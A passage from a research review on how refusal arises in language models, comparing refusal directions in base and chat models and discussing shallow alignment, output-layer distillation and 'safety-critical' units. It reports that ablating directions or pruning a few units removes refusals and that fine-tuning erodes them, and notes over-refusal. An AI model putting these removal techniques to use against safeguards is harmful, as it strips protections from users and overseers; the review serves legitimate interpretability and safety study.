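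Epifantsev and colleagues come closest to observing that connection. They translated the activations at each layer into next-token probabilities, which shows how a prediction develops inside the model. For open questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually refused, the probability of a refusal's opening token rose gradually from about layer 11. Their refusal direction was also most pronounced at layer 11, although they measured it four tokens before the end of the prompt. This match suggests a connection, but the researchers didn't measure either signal during the rest of the response.

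The classifier in *Any-Depth Alignment* got its clearest safety signal from markers in the part of the prompt where Zhao and colleagues found that refusal forms. This could explain why a chat model often continues a harmful answer that someone else has started. The signal is clear just before the response but weak in the tokens that follow, and the opening words that would normally carry it forward are missing.

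Other papers connect the two effects mainly by citation. Gupta and colleagues call the weaker signal under tool use consistent with evidence that safety training is shallow, and *Beyond Shallow Alignment* reviews the two lines of research one after the other. None of the studies discussed so far has tested the connection directly. A test could ablate the direction only at the end of the prompt and over the first few response tokens, then separately over all the later tokens, and compare how many refusals each ablation prevents. If the early ablation accounted for nearly all the prevented refusals, the two effects would be largely the same. It probably wouldn't account for all of them, because in Qi and colleagues' tests Llama-2-7B-Chat often avoided a fully harmful response even after a harmful opening, so something must sometimes bring the model back to refusing.

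## Whether the refusal direction already exists in the base model

Post-training starts from the base model's weights, so a base model and its chat version largely share a coordinate system. Researchers can therefore use a direction from one model in the other. This would be meaningless for two models with separate pre-training, because nothing makes their axes line up. Using the base model's direction on the chat model is called forward transfer, and the reverse is called backward transfer. If post-training only strengthened a refusal mechanism that the base model already had, both should work.

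Three studies have compared refusal directions in this way, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction already exists in base models. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane and colleagues, 2024) concluded that some base models already use it to refuse. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) concluded that post-training changes it.

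### Three studies of base and chat models

In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through four chat models and their base versions. They measured the cosine similarity between the activations at the last token and the chat model's refusal direction. The similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones in both the base and chat models. They inferred that safety training repurposes this representation rather than creating it.

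However, they didn't ablate or add anything in the base models. The result shows that base models' activations differ along the direction, but not that the difference affects what those models write. They also measured activations at a newline straight after the instruction, before any marker for the assistant's reply. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at that point reflect harmfulness more than refusal, so the difference reported in the appendix may mostly reflect harmfulness.

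Arditi and colleagues also assumed that base models don't refuse harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues tested this by giving 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B). They put each request into a simple dialogue format with no system prompt and counted responses that opened with a typical refusal phrase. The base models refused 48 percent of the requests on average, compared with 90 percent for their chat versions.

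Adding a refusal direction from either the base or the chat model raised the base models' refusal rate to over 88 percent. It also made them refuse harmless requests. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating the chat model's direction removed nearly all of the base model's refusals, so Kissane and colleagues concluded that post-training had strengthened an existing mechanism in those two models.

The results were different for LLaMA 1, whose base version refused about half the requests, but bluntly and briefly, whereas its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Adding the base model's own direction often produced an "incompetent refusal", in which the model claims not to understand the request or not to be able to do it. Ablation didn't stop the base model's refusals, and ablating the base model's direction in Vicuna didn't stop Vicuna's refusals either.

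Du and colleagues focused on forward transfer. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to compute a refusal direction for each of three models, namely the base model Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's chat version of it (Instruct), and Tülu 3 8B SFT, a separate fine-tune of the same base. The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with the other two. They tested each direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and repeated part of the experiment on Qwen and Gemma.

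The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused before and after each intervention. The last five rows are from Kissane and colleagues, and the rest are from Du and colleagues.

| Model steered | Source of direction | Ablation, harmful requests | Addition, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B base | Itself | 21 → 17 | 1 → 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | Itself | 98 → 1 | 0 → 100 |
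| | Tülu 3 8B SFT | 98 → 36 | 0 → 98 |
| | Base model | 98 → 95 | 0 → 8 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Itself | 99 → 79 | 1 → 100 |
| | Base model | 99 → 99 | 1 → 85 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | Itself | 85 → 4 | 3 → 68 |
| | Base model | 85 → 13 | 3 → 27 |
| Gemma 2 9B chat | Itself | 98 → 0 | 2 → 75 |
| | Base model | 98 → 87 | 2 → 9 |
| Three base models, average | Base or chat model | – | 48 → over 88 (harmful requests) |
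| Qwen and Gemma base | Chat model | Nearly all refusals removed | Refusals induced |
| LLaMA 1 7B base | Chat model | Little effect | Refusals induced |
| Vicuna 7B | Itself | Refusals removed | – |
| | LLaMA 1 base | Little effect | – |

The studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do, because the results concern transfer in opposite directions. In Gemma 2 9B, which both studies tested, the chat model's refusal direction controlled refusal in the base model, but ablating the base model's direction left the chat model refusing 87 percent of harmful requests.

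In Qwen, ablating the base model's direction cut the chat model's refusals from 85 to 13 percent, nearly as far as ablating the chat model's own direction did. Adding the base model's direction had only a weak effect. Du and colleagues count Qwen as another failure of forward transfer, which seems too harsh given the ablation result.

In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the base model's direction in the base model itself lowered refusals only from 21 to 17 percent. We should hardly expect it to work better in the chat model, so the 95 percent figure is partly evidence that this base model had no single direction behind its refusals.

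### The truthfulness direction as a comparison

Forward transfer could also fail because post-training had changed the model's activations in general. Du and colleagues tested this with a truthfulness direction, the difference between the mean activations on true statements ("The city of Paris is in France") and on false ones. The truthfulness directions of the base, Instruct and SFT models were highly similar.

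They also used the base model's direction to classify statements from the chat model's activations. Across six datasets, its accuracy was within 4 percentage points of the chat model's own direction, and sometimes higher. Adding or subtracting either direction flipped the chat model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about equally well. They tested transfer only from the base model to the chat model, but directions this similar should transfer about equally well from chat to base. Llama-3.1-8B's activations therefore stayed comparable through post-training, and the problem is specific to refusal.

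The comparison isn't perfectly fair, however. For truthfulness, Du and colleagues used the last token of the same statement in every model. For refusal, they chose whichever token worked best, which was the fourth from the end of the prompt in the base model and the last in the Instruct model. The models also had different templates, so some of the low similarity may come from comparing different places in different prompts. This mismatch can't explain everything, because in Gemma both directions came from the last token at the same layer, and forward transfer still failed.

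### Why backward transfer can work when forward transfer fails

Transfer could work only one way between the two models, even though cosine similarity is symmetric, because the models can differ in how much of each direction relates to refusing.

Consider a simplified case with only two dimensions. One records the content of a request, such as its subject and wording, and the other makes refusal words more likely. A base model that seldom refuses might have a difference in means of $b = (3, 0.5)$, mostly content. Its chat version might have $a = (0.5, 3)$, mostly refusal. The cosine between them is

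$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert} = \frac{3 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 3}{9.25} \approx 0.32$$

Ablating $b$'s direction in the chat model changes the difference between harmful and harmless requests from $(0.5, 3)$ to about $(-0.47, 2.84)$. About 95 percent of the refusal component remains, and the model keeps refusing. Ablating $a$'s direction in the base model changes the difference from $(3, 0.5)$ to about $(2.84, -0.47)$, so harmful requests no longer push the model toward refusing.

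Adding the directions has equally lopsided effects. Adding $a$ to the base model raises the refusal component by 3, six times as much as a harmful request does in that model, while adding $b$ to the chat model raises it by only 0.5, a sixth of what a harmful request does there.

The same geometry explains how the findings of Arditi and colleagues and those of Du and colleagues are compatible. In the example, harmful requests raise the base model's activations along the chat model's direction by about 1, even though the angle between the two models' directions is large. Arditi and colleagues looked for this kind of difference, whereas Du and colleagues measured the angle. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a base model can easily have both a clear difference along the chat model's direction and much larger differences along other directions.

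For backward transfer to work, the base model must already respond to the refusal component by writing refusals. This is plausible, since Qi and colleagues showed that base models continue a refusal well once it has begun. Du and colleagues' work on factual knowledge makes an interesting contrast. When they copied whole activations between models, copying from base to chat almost always carried the fact across, but copying from chat to base often failed. The chat model could still use the base model's representations of facts, but it had also developed new ones that the base model couldn't use. With refusal, the base model can use the chat model's signal, but the chat model largely ignores the base model's. (Copying a whole activation is a much bigger change than adding one direction, so the two results are only loosely comparable.)

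### Harm from pre-training, a link from post-training

These results suggest that pre-training gives a model a representation of harm and the ability to produce refusals, while post-training builds or strengthens the link between them. Zhou, Yu and colleagues proposed a very similar account in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024). They trained simple classifiers to separate malicious from normal requests using activations from base and chat models in five families. After the first few layers, accuracy exceeded 95 percent in both kinds of model.

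The researchers then translated the activations in the middle layers into tokens. In chat models, malicious requests produced words with negative associations in these layers and the opening words of a refusal in later ones. Normal requests produced positive words. In the base model Llama-2-7B, both kinds of request produced the same neutral words, such as "answer". They concluded that post-training connects ethical concepts learned in pre-training to the start of a refusal.

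Their evidence for the missing link is better than their evidence for ethical concepts. The malicious requests came from existing safety benchmarks, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones. A classifier could separate the two sets by vocabulary or writing style, which would be consistent with its high accuracy after only a few layers. Kim and Kim's experiment with exploding balloons is stronger evidence that base models distinguish harm from alarming words.

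Work on moral judgement supports the same conclusion. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that moral structure appears in pre-training and that post-training selectively rewires it. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found that the representation of moral content was essentially complete by the end of pre-training. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated it by about 40 degrees (a cosine of 0.757 with its earlier form), and later training left it there.

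The refusal direction changed far more. The cosine between the base model's refusal direction and the chat model's was 0.155, about twice the 0.070 expected from a random direction with similar statistics, so the base model has a weak precursor. Directions computed from different halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly, so the precursor isn't noise. But across 13 checkpoints from late in pre-training, the cosine stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 while the base model's direction settled into its final form. If pre-training had been slowly building the chat model's refusal mechanism, the cosine should have grown.

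*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) followed a smaller model, OLMo 2 1B, through its released checkpoints. The base model rarely refused, and ablating its refusal direction had almost no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of the 60 harmful prompts, and its refusal direction was effective and closely aligned with the final model's. This places the change in post-training, but the base model refused so rarely that ablation couldn't have had much effect, whatever its activations contained. Adding the later direction to the base model would have been a better test.

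The refusal rates are further evidence that post-training does more than raise a general tendency to refuse. It also seems to make refusal depend more closely on harm. Llama-3.1-8B's base model already refused 21 percent of harmful requests and 1 percent of harmless ones. Post-training raised the rate for harmful requests to 98 percent, which multiplied the odds of refusal by about 184. If it had multiplied the odds for harmless requests by the same factor, the chat model would have refused about 65 percent of them, but it refused none. This calculation is rough because it treats all requests of a kind as alike, and the 1 percent reflects a single refused request. But even if the base model's true rate for harmless requests were 0.1 percent, the same factor would raise it to about 16 percent.

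Refusal may also depend on different representations in different models. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between matched requests to see which parts affected refusal and moral judgement. In OLMo-3, swapping the part that represents moral content reproduced 66 percent of the full effect on judgement but only 24 percent of the effect on refusal, which seemed to respond mainly to a narrower harm signal. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same swap reproduced 79 percent of the effect on judgement and 85 percent of the effect on refusal. With only 42 pairs of requests, the gap in OLMo-3 could be due to chance. If it is real, post-training can connect refusal to different parts of what a model learned in pre-training.

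### Results that this account does not fit

If post-training links a pre-existing harm signal to refusal, adding that signal to a chat model should make it refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that adding a harmfulness direction taken from the chat model itself did this. But adding the base model's direction, which should mostly represent harm, raised the refusal rate on harmless requests to only 8 percent in Llama-3.1-8B Instruct and 9 percent in Gemma.

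Ablation raises a similar problem. Llama-3.1-8B Instruct still refused 95 percent of harmful requests with the base model's direction ablated. If that direction carried the harm signal that the link depends on, ablating it should have left the chat model unable to tell which requests to refuse. The two-dimensional example avoids this problem only because its content component has no effect on refusal.

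The account could still be correct if harm occupies several directions in the base model, so that the link still works after one is removed. Alternatively, the base model's direction may represent something other than harm that separates the two sets of prompts, such as their subject matter or the model's uncertainty about how to respond. Both explanations are plausible, and Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent refusal directions in chat models. But neither explanation was part of the original account, and Du and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish between them. A direct test would be to use Zhao and colleagues' method to find a harmfulness direction in the base model, at the end of the user's request, and add it to the chat model.

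Adding the base model's direction made Tülu 3 8B SFT refuse 85 percent of harmless requests, compared with 59 percent for the base model. Du and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning leaves a model prone to refuse and that later preference optimization reduced this tendency in Instruct. That may be right, but Tülu 3 8B SFT isn't an earlier stage of Instruct. Different developers trained the two models on different data, so other differences in training could also explain the result.

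More surprisingly, the Tülu model's direction worked well in Instruct, cutting refusals of harmful requests from 98 to 36 percent and raising refusals of harmless ones to 98 percent. The two post-training runs evidently arrived at similar mechanisms, though neither resembled the base model's own direction. The base model may already have had an easy way to produce refusal words that it seldom used, and both runs may have learned to use it. Or the mechanisms may be similar because the two datasets contained similar refusals. The first explanation would support the superficial alignment hypothesis, but nobody has tested the two against each other.

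Qwen 1.5 and LLaMA 1 don't fit this account. In Qwen 1.5, ablating the base model's direction removed most of the chat model's refusals, so the link between the direction and refusal seems to have existed before post-training. LLaMA 1's base model refused at about the average rate for the three base models, but ablation didn't stop its refusals, which suggests that they came from some other mechanism.

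### Chatbot text in the pre-training data

Qwen's base model may have had that link because its pre-training wasn't limited to ordinary text. After Kissane and colleagues published their results, Lawrence Chan pointed out that Qwen2's developers had used earlier Qwen models to filter and write pre-training data. They had also mixed in instruction data, as they had with previous Qwen models. Such a base model has already had some of what other developers would call post-training.

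Gemma 2's developers filtered its pre-training data to reduce harmful output. Such filtering could encourage refusal even if none of the text came from a chatbot. If a filter removes documents in which someone answers a dangerous question but keeps those in which someone declines, the model will learn that such questions usually get a refusal.

Chatbot conversations also spread across the web after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's davinci-002 as a relatively clean base model because nobody can rule out that newer ones, such as Llama and Mistral, were trained on other models' outputs. But davinci-002 is little help in looking for a refusal direction, because OpenAI hasn't released its weights and outsiders can't examine its activations.

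Some developers put refusals into pre-training on purpose. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turned harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why, and replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with various names and occupations for variety. A base model trained on this data could well have the same refusal direction as its chat version. The superficial alignment hypothesis would then be literally true of its refusals, but only because the developers had moved safety training to an earlier stage.

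The objection is therefore serious, but contamination can't account for every refusal by a base model. LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests, even though its web data predates ChatGPT and its other sources, such as books and code, were a small part of the mixture and unlikely to contain chatbot refusals. In a later check, Pythia 12B, whose training data dates from 2020, refused 13 percent of harmful requests with a bare dialogue format and all of them when the prompt also described a helpful and polite AI assistant. Many of those responses were incompetent refusals, and the check didn't include harmless requests, so Pythia may have been declining everything.

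A base model could learn to refuse from ordinary text, since people on forums and in customer service often write that they are sorry, can't help or don't know how. A model predicting what a polite assistant would say to a criminal might also predict a refusal. But counting refusal phrases doesn't distinguish "I can't help you because this is dangerous" from "I don't know how to do that". Du and colleagues' list of phrases includes "I don't", so some of the base-model responses counted as refusals could be admissions of ignorance.

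Contamination might explain how base models refuse better than it explains why they refuse at all. The base models that refused like chatbots, Qwen and Gemma, both came after ChatGPT, and backward ablation worked in both. Forward ablation worked best in Qwen, the model with the clearest evidence of instruction data in pre-training. It had little effect in Gemma and Llama-3.1-8B, and it failed in LLaMA 1. We would expect this pattern if chat-like data in pre-training builds the link early, but it rests on four pairs of models, and Qwen is also by far the smallest. Kissane and colleagues note that LLaMA 1 often gave poor answers in general, so its different behaviour could be due to weaker abilities rather than cleaner data.

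Llama-3.1-8B also shows that a recent base model does not necessarily share its chat version's refusal mechanism. Meta released the base model in 2024, well after chatbot text had become common online, but it still refused only about a fifth of harmful requests.

### What a clean test needs

A clean test needs a base model whose training data contains no chatbot output, instruction data or safety filtering. One way to get such a model is to train only on old text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They also made instruction-tuned versions, including one tuned on 1,000 examples modelled on LIMA. The responses in those examples use almost only words from historical documents.

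This rules out contamination in pre-training about as well as anything could, although a corpus of old text can still contain later material. Luo and colleagues note that another historical model, with a cutoff of 1930, correctly named who was US president in 1936. They also used modern models to make their own instruction data. Claude Opus wrote the instructions for the LIMA-style set, and a language model helped select the responses. A test of refusal would also need refusals written by people and harmful requests that make sense in 1913, perhaps about poisons or dynamite.

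The larger problem is the 1913 base model's limited ability. It answered 43.3 percent of the questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, compared with 50.8 percent for GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019, and 77.4 percent for Qwen3-4B, though the test favours models trained on modern science. If the 1913 model failed to refuse a harmful request, we couldn't easily tell whether it lacked a link between harm and refusal or hadn't understood the request.

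A better experiment would train two otherwise identical base models on modern text, one with chatbot conversations and instruction data and one without, then give both the same post-training. Researchers could compute all the directions from the same prompts, at the same layer and token, and test addition and ablation with both forward and backward transfer. They would need harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, random directions as a control, and judges who distinguish refusals based on harm from admissions of ignorance. If backward transfer still worked in the model trained without chatbot and instruction data, ordinary text would be enough to create a mechanism for refusal. If forward transfer worked only in the model trained with that data, the link from harm to refusal in models like Qwen would probably have come from earlier chatbots.

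## How much safety behaviour a few changed components can carry

If a base model already recognizes harm and can write a refusal, post-training might only have to add a small link between the two. To find out how small this link can be, one study changed only the last layer of a base model, and another looked for the few components that a chat model's refusals depend on.

### Copying a chat model into the output layer

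A transformer's output layer multiplies the last layer's vector, $h$, by a matrix $W$ to score every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the next-token probabilities. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* defines superficial knowledge as what a base model can learn through changes to $W$ alone.

To extract this part from a chat model, Chen and colleagues used distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's probabilities. They froze the base model and added a trainable matrix $\Delta W$ to its output layer, so that the scores became

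$$s = (W + \Delta W)\,h$$

They then gave the base and chat models the same text, measured the KL divergence between their predictions at each position, and adjusted $\Delta W$ to reduce the total. They didn't train on outside examples, because those could have taught the base model things the chat model had never learned.

The training text came from about 3,100 questions in four benchmarks, and the researchers tested the result on other questions from the same benchmarks. For GSM8K, they checked whether the last number in each response matched the correct answer. For ToxiGen, a classifier scored how toxic the responses were, with 0 as the best score. For the harmful requests in AdvBench, a GPT model rated responses from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share with the worst rating. For TruthfulQA, the table gives the share of answers that two other models judged both true and informative.

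| Model | GSM8K | ToxiGen | AdvBench | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B base | 3.7% | 0.77 | 66% | 34% |
| with LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 0.86 | 84% | 42% |
| with URIAL's prompt | 4.9% | 0.00 | 7% | 41% |
| with new output layer | 14.0% | 0.00 | 0% | 66% |
| Chat version | 23.0% | 0.00 | 0% | 68% |
| Llama-2-13B base | 6.6% | 0.85 | 80% | 23% |
| with new output layer | 22.6% | 0.00 | 0% | 55% |
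| Chat version | 32.4% | 0.00 | 0% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B base | 22.4% | 0.86 | 92% | 33% |
| with new output layer | 27.7% | 0.00 | 12% | 64% |
| Chat version | 44.0% | 0.00 | 6% | 75% |
| Qwen 3B base | 63.8% | 0.81 | 29% | 40% |
| with new output layer | 67.0% | 0.00 | 0% | 65% |
| Chat version | 72.3% | 0.00 | 0% | 74% |

On the two safety benchmarks, the new output layer did as well as full post-training, or nearly as well for Mistral. In mathematics, it recovered between 25 percent (Mistral) and 62 percent (Llama-2-13B) of the chat version's gain. One problem asked for the total cost of several dozen pastries at three different prices. The base model added up the prices and ignored the quantities. With the new output layer, it followed the chat model's step-by-step format and multiplied correctly, but then added 204, 160 and 330 and got 894 instead of 694.

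Chen and colleagues also count TruthfulQA among the tasks that need deeper knowledge. The evidence for this is weaker because the new layer recovered at least two thirds of the gain in every model. For Llama-2-7B, the remaining gap was two questions out of 100.

The first tokens of a response matter most for refusal, and the new layer brought the KL divergence from the chat model close to zero over roughly the first ten. More divergence remained later in the response.

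### What the output layer needs from the layers below

The new matrix gives each token $v$ its own row $\delta_v$ and adds $\delta_v \cdot h$ to that token's score. For the token "I", this amounts to a linear classifier on the base model's activations $h$. It can raise the score of "I" after harmful requests and lower it after harmless ones only if $h$ already differs consistently between them.

The invented base model opens with "I" 5 percent of the time after both harmful and harmless requests. A row that adds 5 to the score for "I" after harmful requests and subtracts 5 after harmless ones would change the rates to about 89 percent and 0.04 percent. Changing the output layer is enough because the base model's activations already distinguish the two kinds of request, even though its output shows no preference for refusing harmful ones.

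The safety result therefore partly measures the base model. It fits other evidence that base models represent harm. For example, *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that individual neurons in four Qwen3 base models separate harmful from harmless prompts. But the classifier could have picked out the AdvBench requests by vocabulary and subject matter alone, because most of the other training questions were about mathematics, common misconceptions or social groups.

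A second version of the method used even less of the base model. It took the base model's highest token scores instead of $h$ and learned a linear map from these to the chat model's changes. Chen and colleagues trained this map on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and attached it to the 13-billion-parameter base model. The share of AdvBench responses with the worst rating then fell from 80 percent to zero.

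They also used the map to repair a damaged chat model. Further fine-tuning had raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's share of worst-rated responses from 0 to 96 percent. Attaching the map lowered the share to 8 percent, while URIAL's prompt lowered it only to 93 percent. The map slightly reduced the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 46.6 to 45.6 percent. The fine-tuned model had evidently kept enough information to tell these requests apart but no longer acted on that information. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) makes the same distinction between losing safe behaviour and losing information about harm.

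The distillation shows that one linear layer can reproduce the chat model's refusals on these benchmarks, so the link need not be more complicated than that for requests this obvious. But none of this shows that Meta's post-training worked through the output layer. Meta could change every layer, and the refusal directions that Arditi and colleagues ablated act on the layers before the output.

The change is also not especially small. Llama-2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so $\Delta W$ has about 131 million entries, or roughly 2 percent of the model's parameters. This fits Vergara-Browne and colleagues' objection that training this layer is inefficient.

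### Safety training as a two-way choice

In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2024) propose a version of the hypothesis for safety alone. They claim that when a model can already carry out malicious requests, safety training teaches it to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request, and gives it a few standard ways to refuse. They call this choice the model's "reasoning direction", which is a tendency to answer or refuse, not a direction in the residual stream.

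Narrowing the claim to safety makes it easier to rule out missing knowledge as an explanation. A model that fails at mathematics may lack either the knowledge or the right format. A model that writes bomb-making instructions on request clearly has the knowledge, so if it refuses after safety training, the training must have changed something else. However, this argument covers only the knowledge needed to answer. Deciding whether to answer also depends on recognising harmful requests, which a model might be unable to do even if it could answer every request.

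To compare models with and without safety training, Li and Kim fine-tuned base models on LIMA's examples after removing the 13 that dealt with safety. This provides a control that Zhou and colleagues' study lacked. Llama-2-7B became much better at following instructions, and its MT-Bench score for first answers rose from 1.58 to 4.51. But it did not learn to refuse harmful requests. Llama Guard classified 95.3 percent of its AdvBench responses as unsafe, compared with 96.7 percent for the base model. Fine-tuning on a safety dataset then reduced this to 1.1 percent without lowering the MT-Bench score.

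None of the four base models in this experiment refused any AdvBench requests, as measured by counting refusal phrases. Kissane and colleagues had found that one of these models, LLaMA 1 7B, refused about half of the harmful requests they gave it. The difference probably comes mainly from how the prompts were formatted, so a base model's refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing the exact prompt.

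Li and Kim then looked for the choice between refusing and complying in the models' activations. They added either "Sorry, I can't..." or "Here's how..." to a harmful request and measured how far each addition moved the activations. The refusal moved them less in the models with safety training, and the compliant opening moved them less in the others. Li and Kim call this evidence necessary but not sufficient. It mostly confirms that each model's activations are already closer to those for the response it is about to give.

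### Removing and freezing safety units

If safety is a simple choice, a small part of the model might be enough for it. Li and Kim tested this on individual neurons and channels, which they call units. They gave unit $j$ the importance score

$$I_j = \mathrm{Var}(x_j)\,\lVert w_j \rVert^2$$

where $x_j$ is the unit's activation and $w_j$ holds the weights that pass it on. A unit matters if its activation varies a lot and later computations give it a large weight. They computed one score on refusals of harmful requests and another on ordinary instructions, and used the two to sort the units into four classes:

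- *Safety-critical units* matter much more for refusals than for ordinary instructions.
- *Utility-critical units* matter much more for ordinary instructions.
- *Redundant units* matter little for either.
- *Complex units* are all the rest, and contribute to both.

The researchers set the boundaries by removing different numbers of units and checking what the model lost. In the table, utility is the average accuracy on six standard tests, and the last two columns give the percentage of harmful requests that the model did not refuse.

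| Units removed | Share of all units | Utility | Not refused, with system prompt | Not refused, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7B-Chat** | | | | |
| None | – | 58.3 | 3 | 18 |
| Safety-critical | 1.3% | 56.9 | 19 | 84 |
| Utility-critical | 13.3% | 42.7 | 23 | 48 |
| Redundant | 14.8% | 55.5 | 6 | 19 |
| **Llama-3-8B-Instruct** | | | | |
| None | – | 61.2 | 2 | 29 |
| Safety-critical | 1.4% | 57.6 | 80 | 93 |
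| Utility-critical | 6.8% | 44.4 | 16 | 24 |
| Redundant | 6.6% | 60.8 | 1 | 24 |

The complex units make up the remaining 71 percent of Llama 2 and 85 percent of Llama 3. The test counts any response without a typical refusal phrase, even gibberish, as a failure to refuse. That may explain why Llama 2 refused less often without its utility-critical units, since its ability to predict ordinary text had collapsed. Removing the safety-critical units hardly affected that ability, so the resulting failures to refuse are more likely to be real answers.

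Llama 2's system prompt protected the model about as well here as it did when Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction. Removing these units therefore probably also impairs the model's default tendency to refuse more than its ability to follow instructions about refusing.

These results show that refusal is easy to remove, not that a few units are enough to produce it. Li and Kim acknowledge this when they describe safety as "relying on (not constructed by)" the safety-critical units. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about its pruning experiments, which removed the weights that models need to write harmful answers. Those weights can't produce such answers on their own, because a model that keeps only them stops working.

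Orgad and colleagues also compared base and chat models. In chat models, they could remove much of the ability to write harmful answers with little damage to other abilities. In base models, that ability was much harder to separate from the others. A small, separable set of components in a chat model can therefore be a product of chat training, and its size is weak evidence of how much that training changed the model.

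Fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary data often weakens its refusals. Li and Kim also tested whether freezing some units during fine-tuning prevents this. In one version they froze about 7.5 percent of the units, made up of the safety-critical ones and the most important complex ones. In another they froze the safety-critical units and all the complex ones. They trained the partly frozen models for twice as long so that they learned the new data about as well as the unfrozen model. The table shows the percentage of responses to HEx-PHI that GPT-4 gave the worst harm rating.

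| Chat model | New data | Before fine-tuning | Nothing frozen | About 7.5% frozen | Safety-critical and all complex units frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| | Dolly | 0.3 | 18.8 | 10.6 | 9.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Alpaca | 3.0 | 23.0 | 19.4 | 18.7 |
| | Dolly | 3.0 | 37.2 | 28.2 | 23.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Alpaca | 18.8 | 70.0 | 58.8 | 54.4 |
| | GSM8K | 18.8 | 66.7 | 64.7 | 62.8 |

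(For Llama 3, limited computing power led them to freeze the first 12 layers as well.)

Freezing helped in every case, but it prevented around half of the damage or more only in Llama 2. The last column is a problem for the idea that safety resides in particular units. For Llama 2, that column shows the results of freezing about 72 percent of the model, including every unit classified as relevant to safety. The harmful rate still rose from 0.3 to 9 percent after training on Dolly, presumably because the unfrozen units changed the inputs that the frozen ones received.

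It also isn't clear how much the choice of units matters. For comparison with their own selection, Li and Kim froze a similar number of neurons selected by another group's method. After the models were fine-tuned on Alpaca, Llama Guard classified 12.1 percent of responses as unsafe with Li and Kim's selection frozen, 12.4 percent with the other group's, and 18.4 percent with nothing frozen. Li and Kim's selection did better on other measures, but a random set of the same size would have been a useful baseline.

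The most direct test would be to give a base model safety training while allowing only a few units to change. Li and Kim came close by training only the 20 percent of LLaMA 7B's units that they had classified as redundant. The model scored higher on MT-Bench than one with all its units trained (3.5 against 2.83 on first questions), but lower on MMLU. However, they trained it on Alpaca's general instructions and assumed the result would carry over to safety.

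In the official Llama 2 chat model, by contrast, post-training seems to have repurposed useful units and left most of the redundant ones unused. About nine tenths of the model's safety-critical units had counted as useful in the base model, and only a tenth as redundant.

### Whether the tests would detect poor judgement

AdvBench and HEx-PHI contain only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on both. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* describes a similar weakness in language models used as safety judges, which can rely on surface cues and treat a refusal as a sign of safety.

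The other benchmarks show that the models don't refuse everything. Llama-2-7B with its new output layer gave true and informative answers to 66 percent of the TruthfulQA questions, and Li and Kim's safety-trained models kept their MT-Bench scores. The six utility tests in their pruning experiments are less informative, because they compare the probabilities that the model gives to fixed answer options. A model could do well on these tests and still refuse the same questions in conversation.

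None of these benchmarks focuses on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A model can do very well on AdvBench and still handle such requests badly, as Kim and Kim's safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B did on XSTest. A new output layer that reacted to words like "bomb" and "kill" could have produced the same AdvBench results as one that recognized harm. Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, themselves attribute superficial safety to training methods that assume a model will learn the safety judgement implicitly.

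Running XSTest on the base model with its new output layer, and on the chat model it imitates, would help to settle this. Llama-2-7B-Chat is itself overcautious, so comparing the two models request by request would be more informative than comparing their overall refusal rates. If they refused the same harmless requests and answered the same others, a linear readout of the base model's activations would be enough to draw even fairly fine distinctions, and the case that safety training is superficial would be much stronger. If the base model with the new layer refused many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and the chat model answered them, post-training must have improved the distinction between harmful and harmless requests in the layers below the output layer.

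## Measuring superficiality by the length of the shortest program

The output layer that Chen and colleagues trained contains 131 million new numbers, while the URIAL prompt has about a thousand tokens. Both made base models refuse, but it isn't obvious how to compare their sizes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues provide a common unit, the bit. They ask how short a program can be and still reach a target score on a task, when it can use a model's weights and those weights don't count toward its length.

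### Task complexity

In their definition, a task consists of possible inputs and outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a function that scores each answer. For school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and the function gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is its average over inputs drawn from the distribution. The *task complexity* at score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches this score:

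$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

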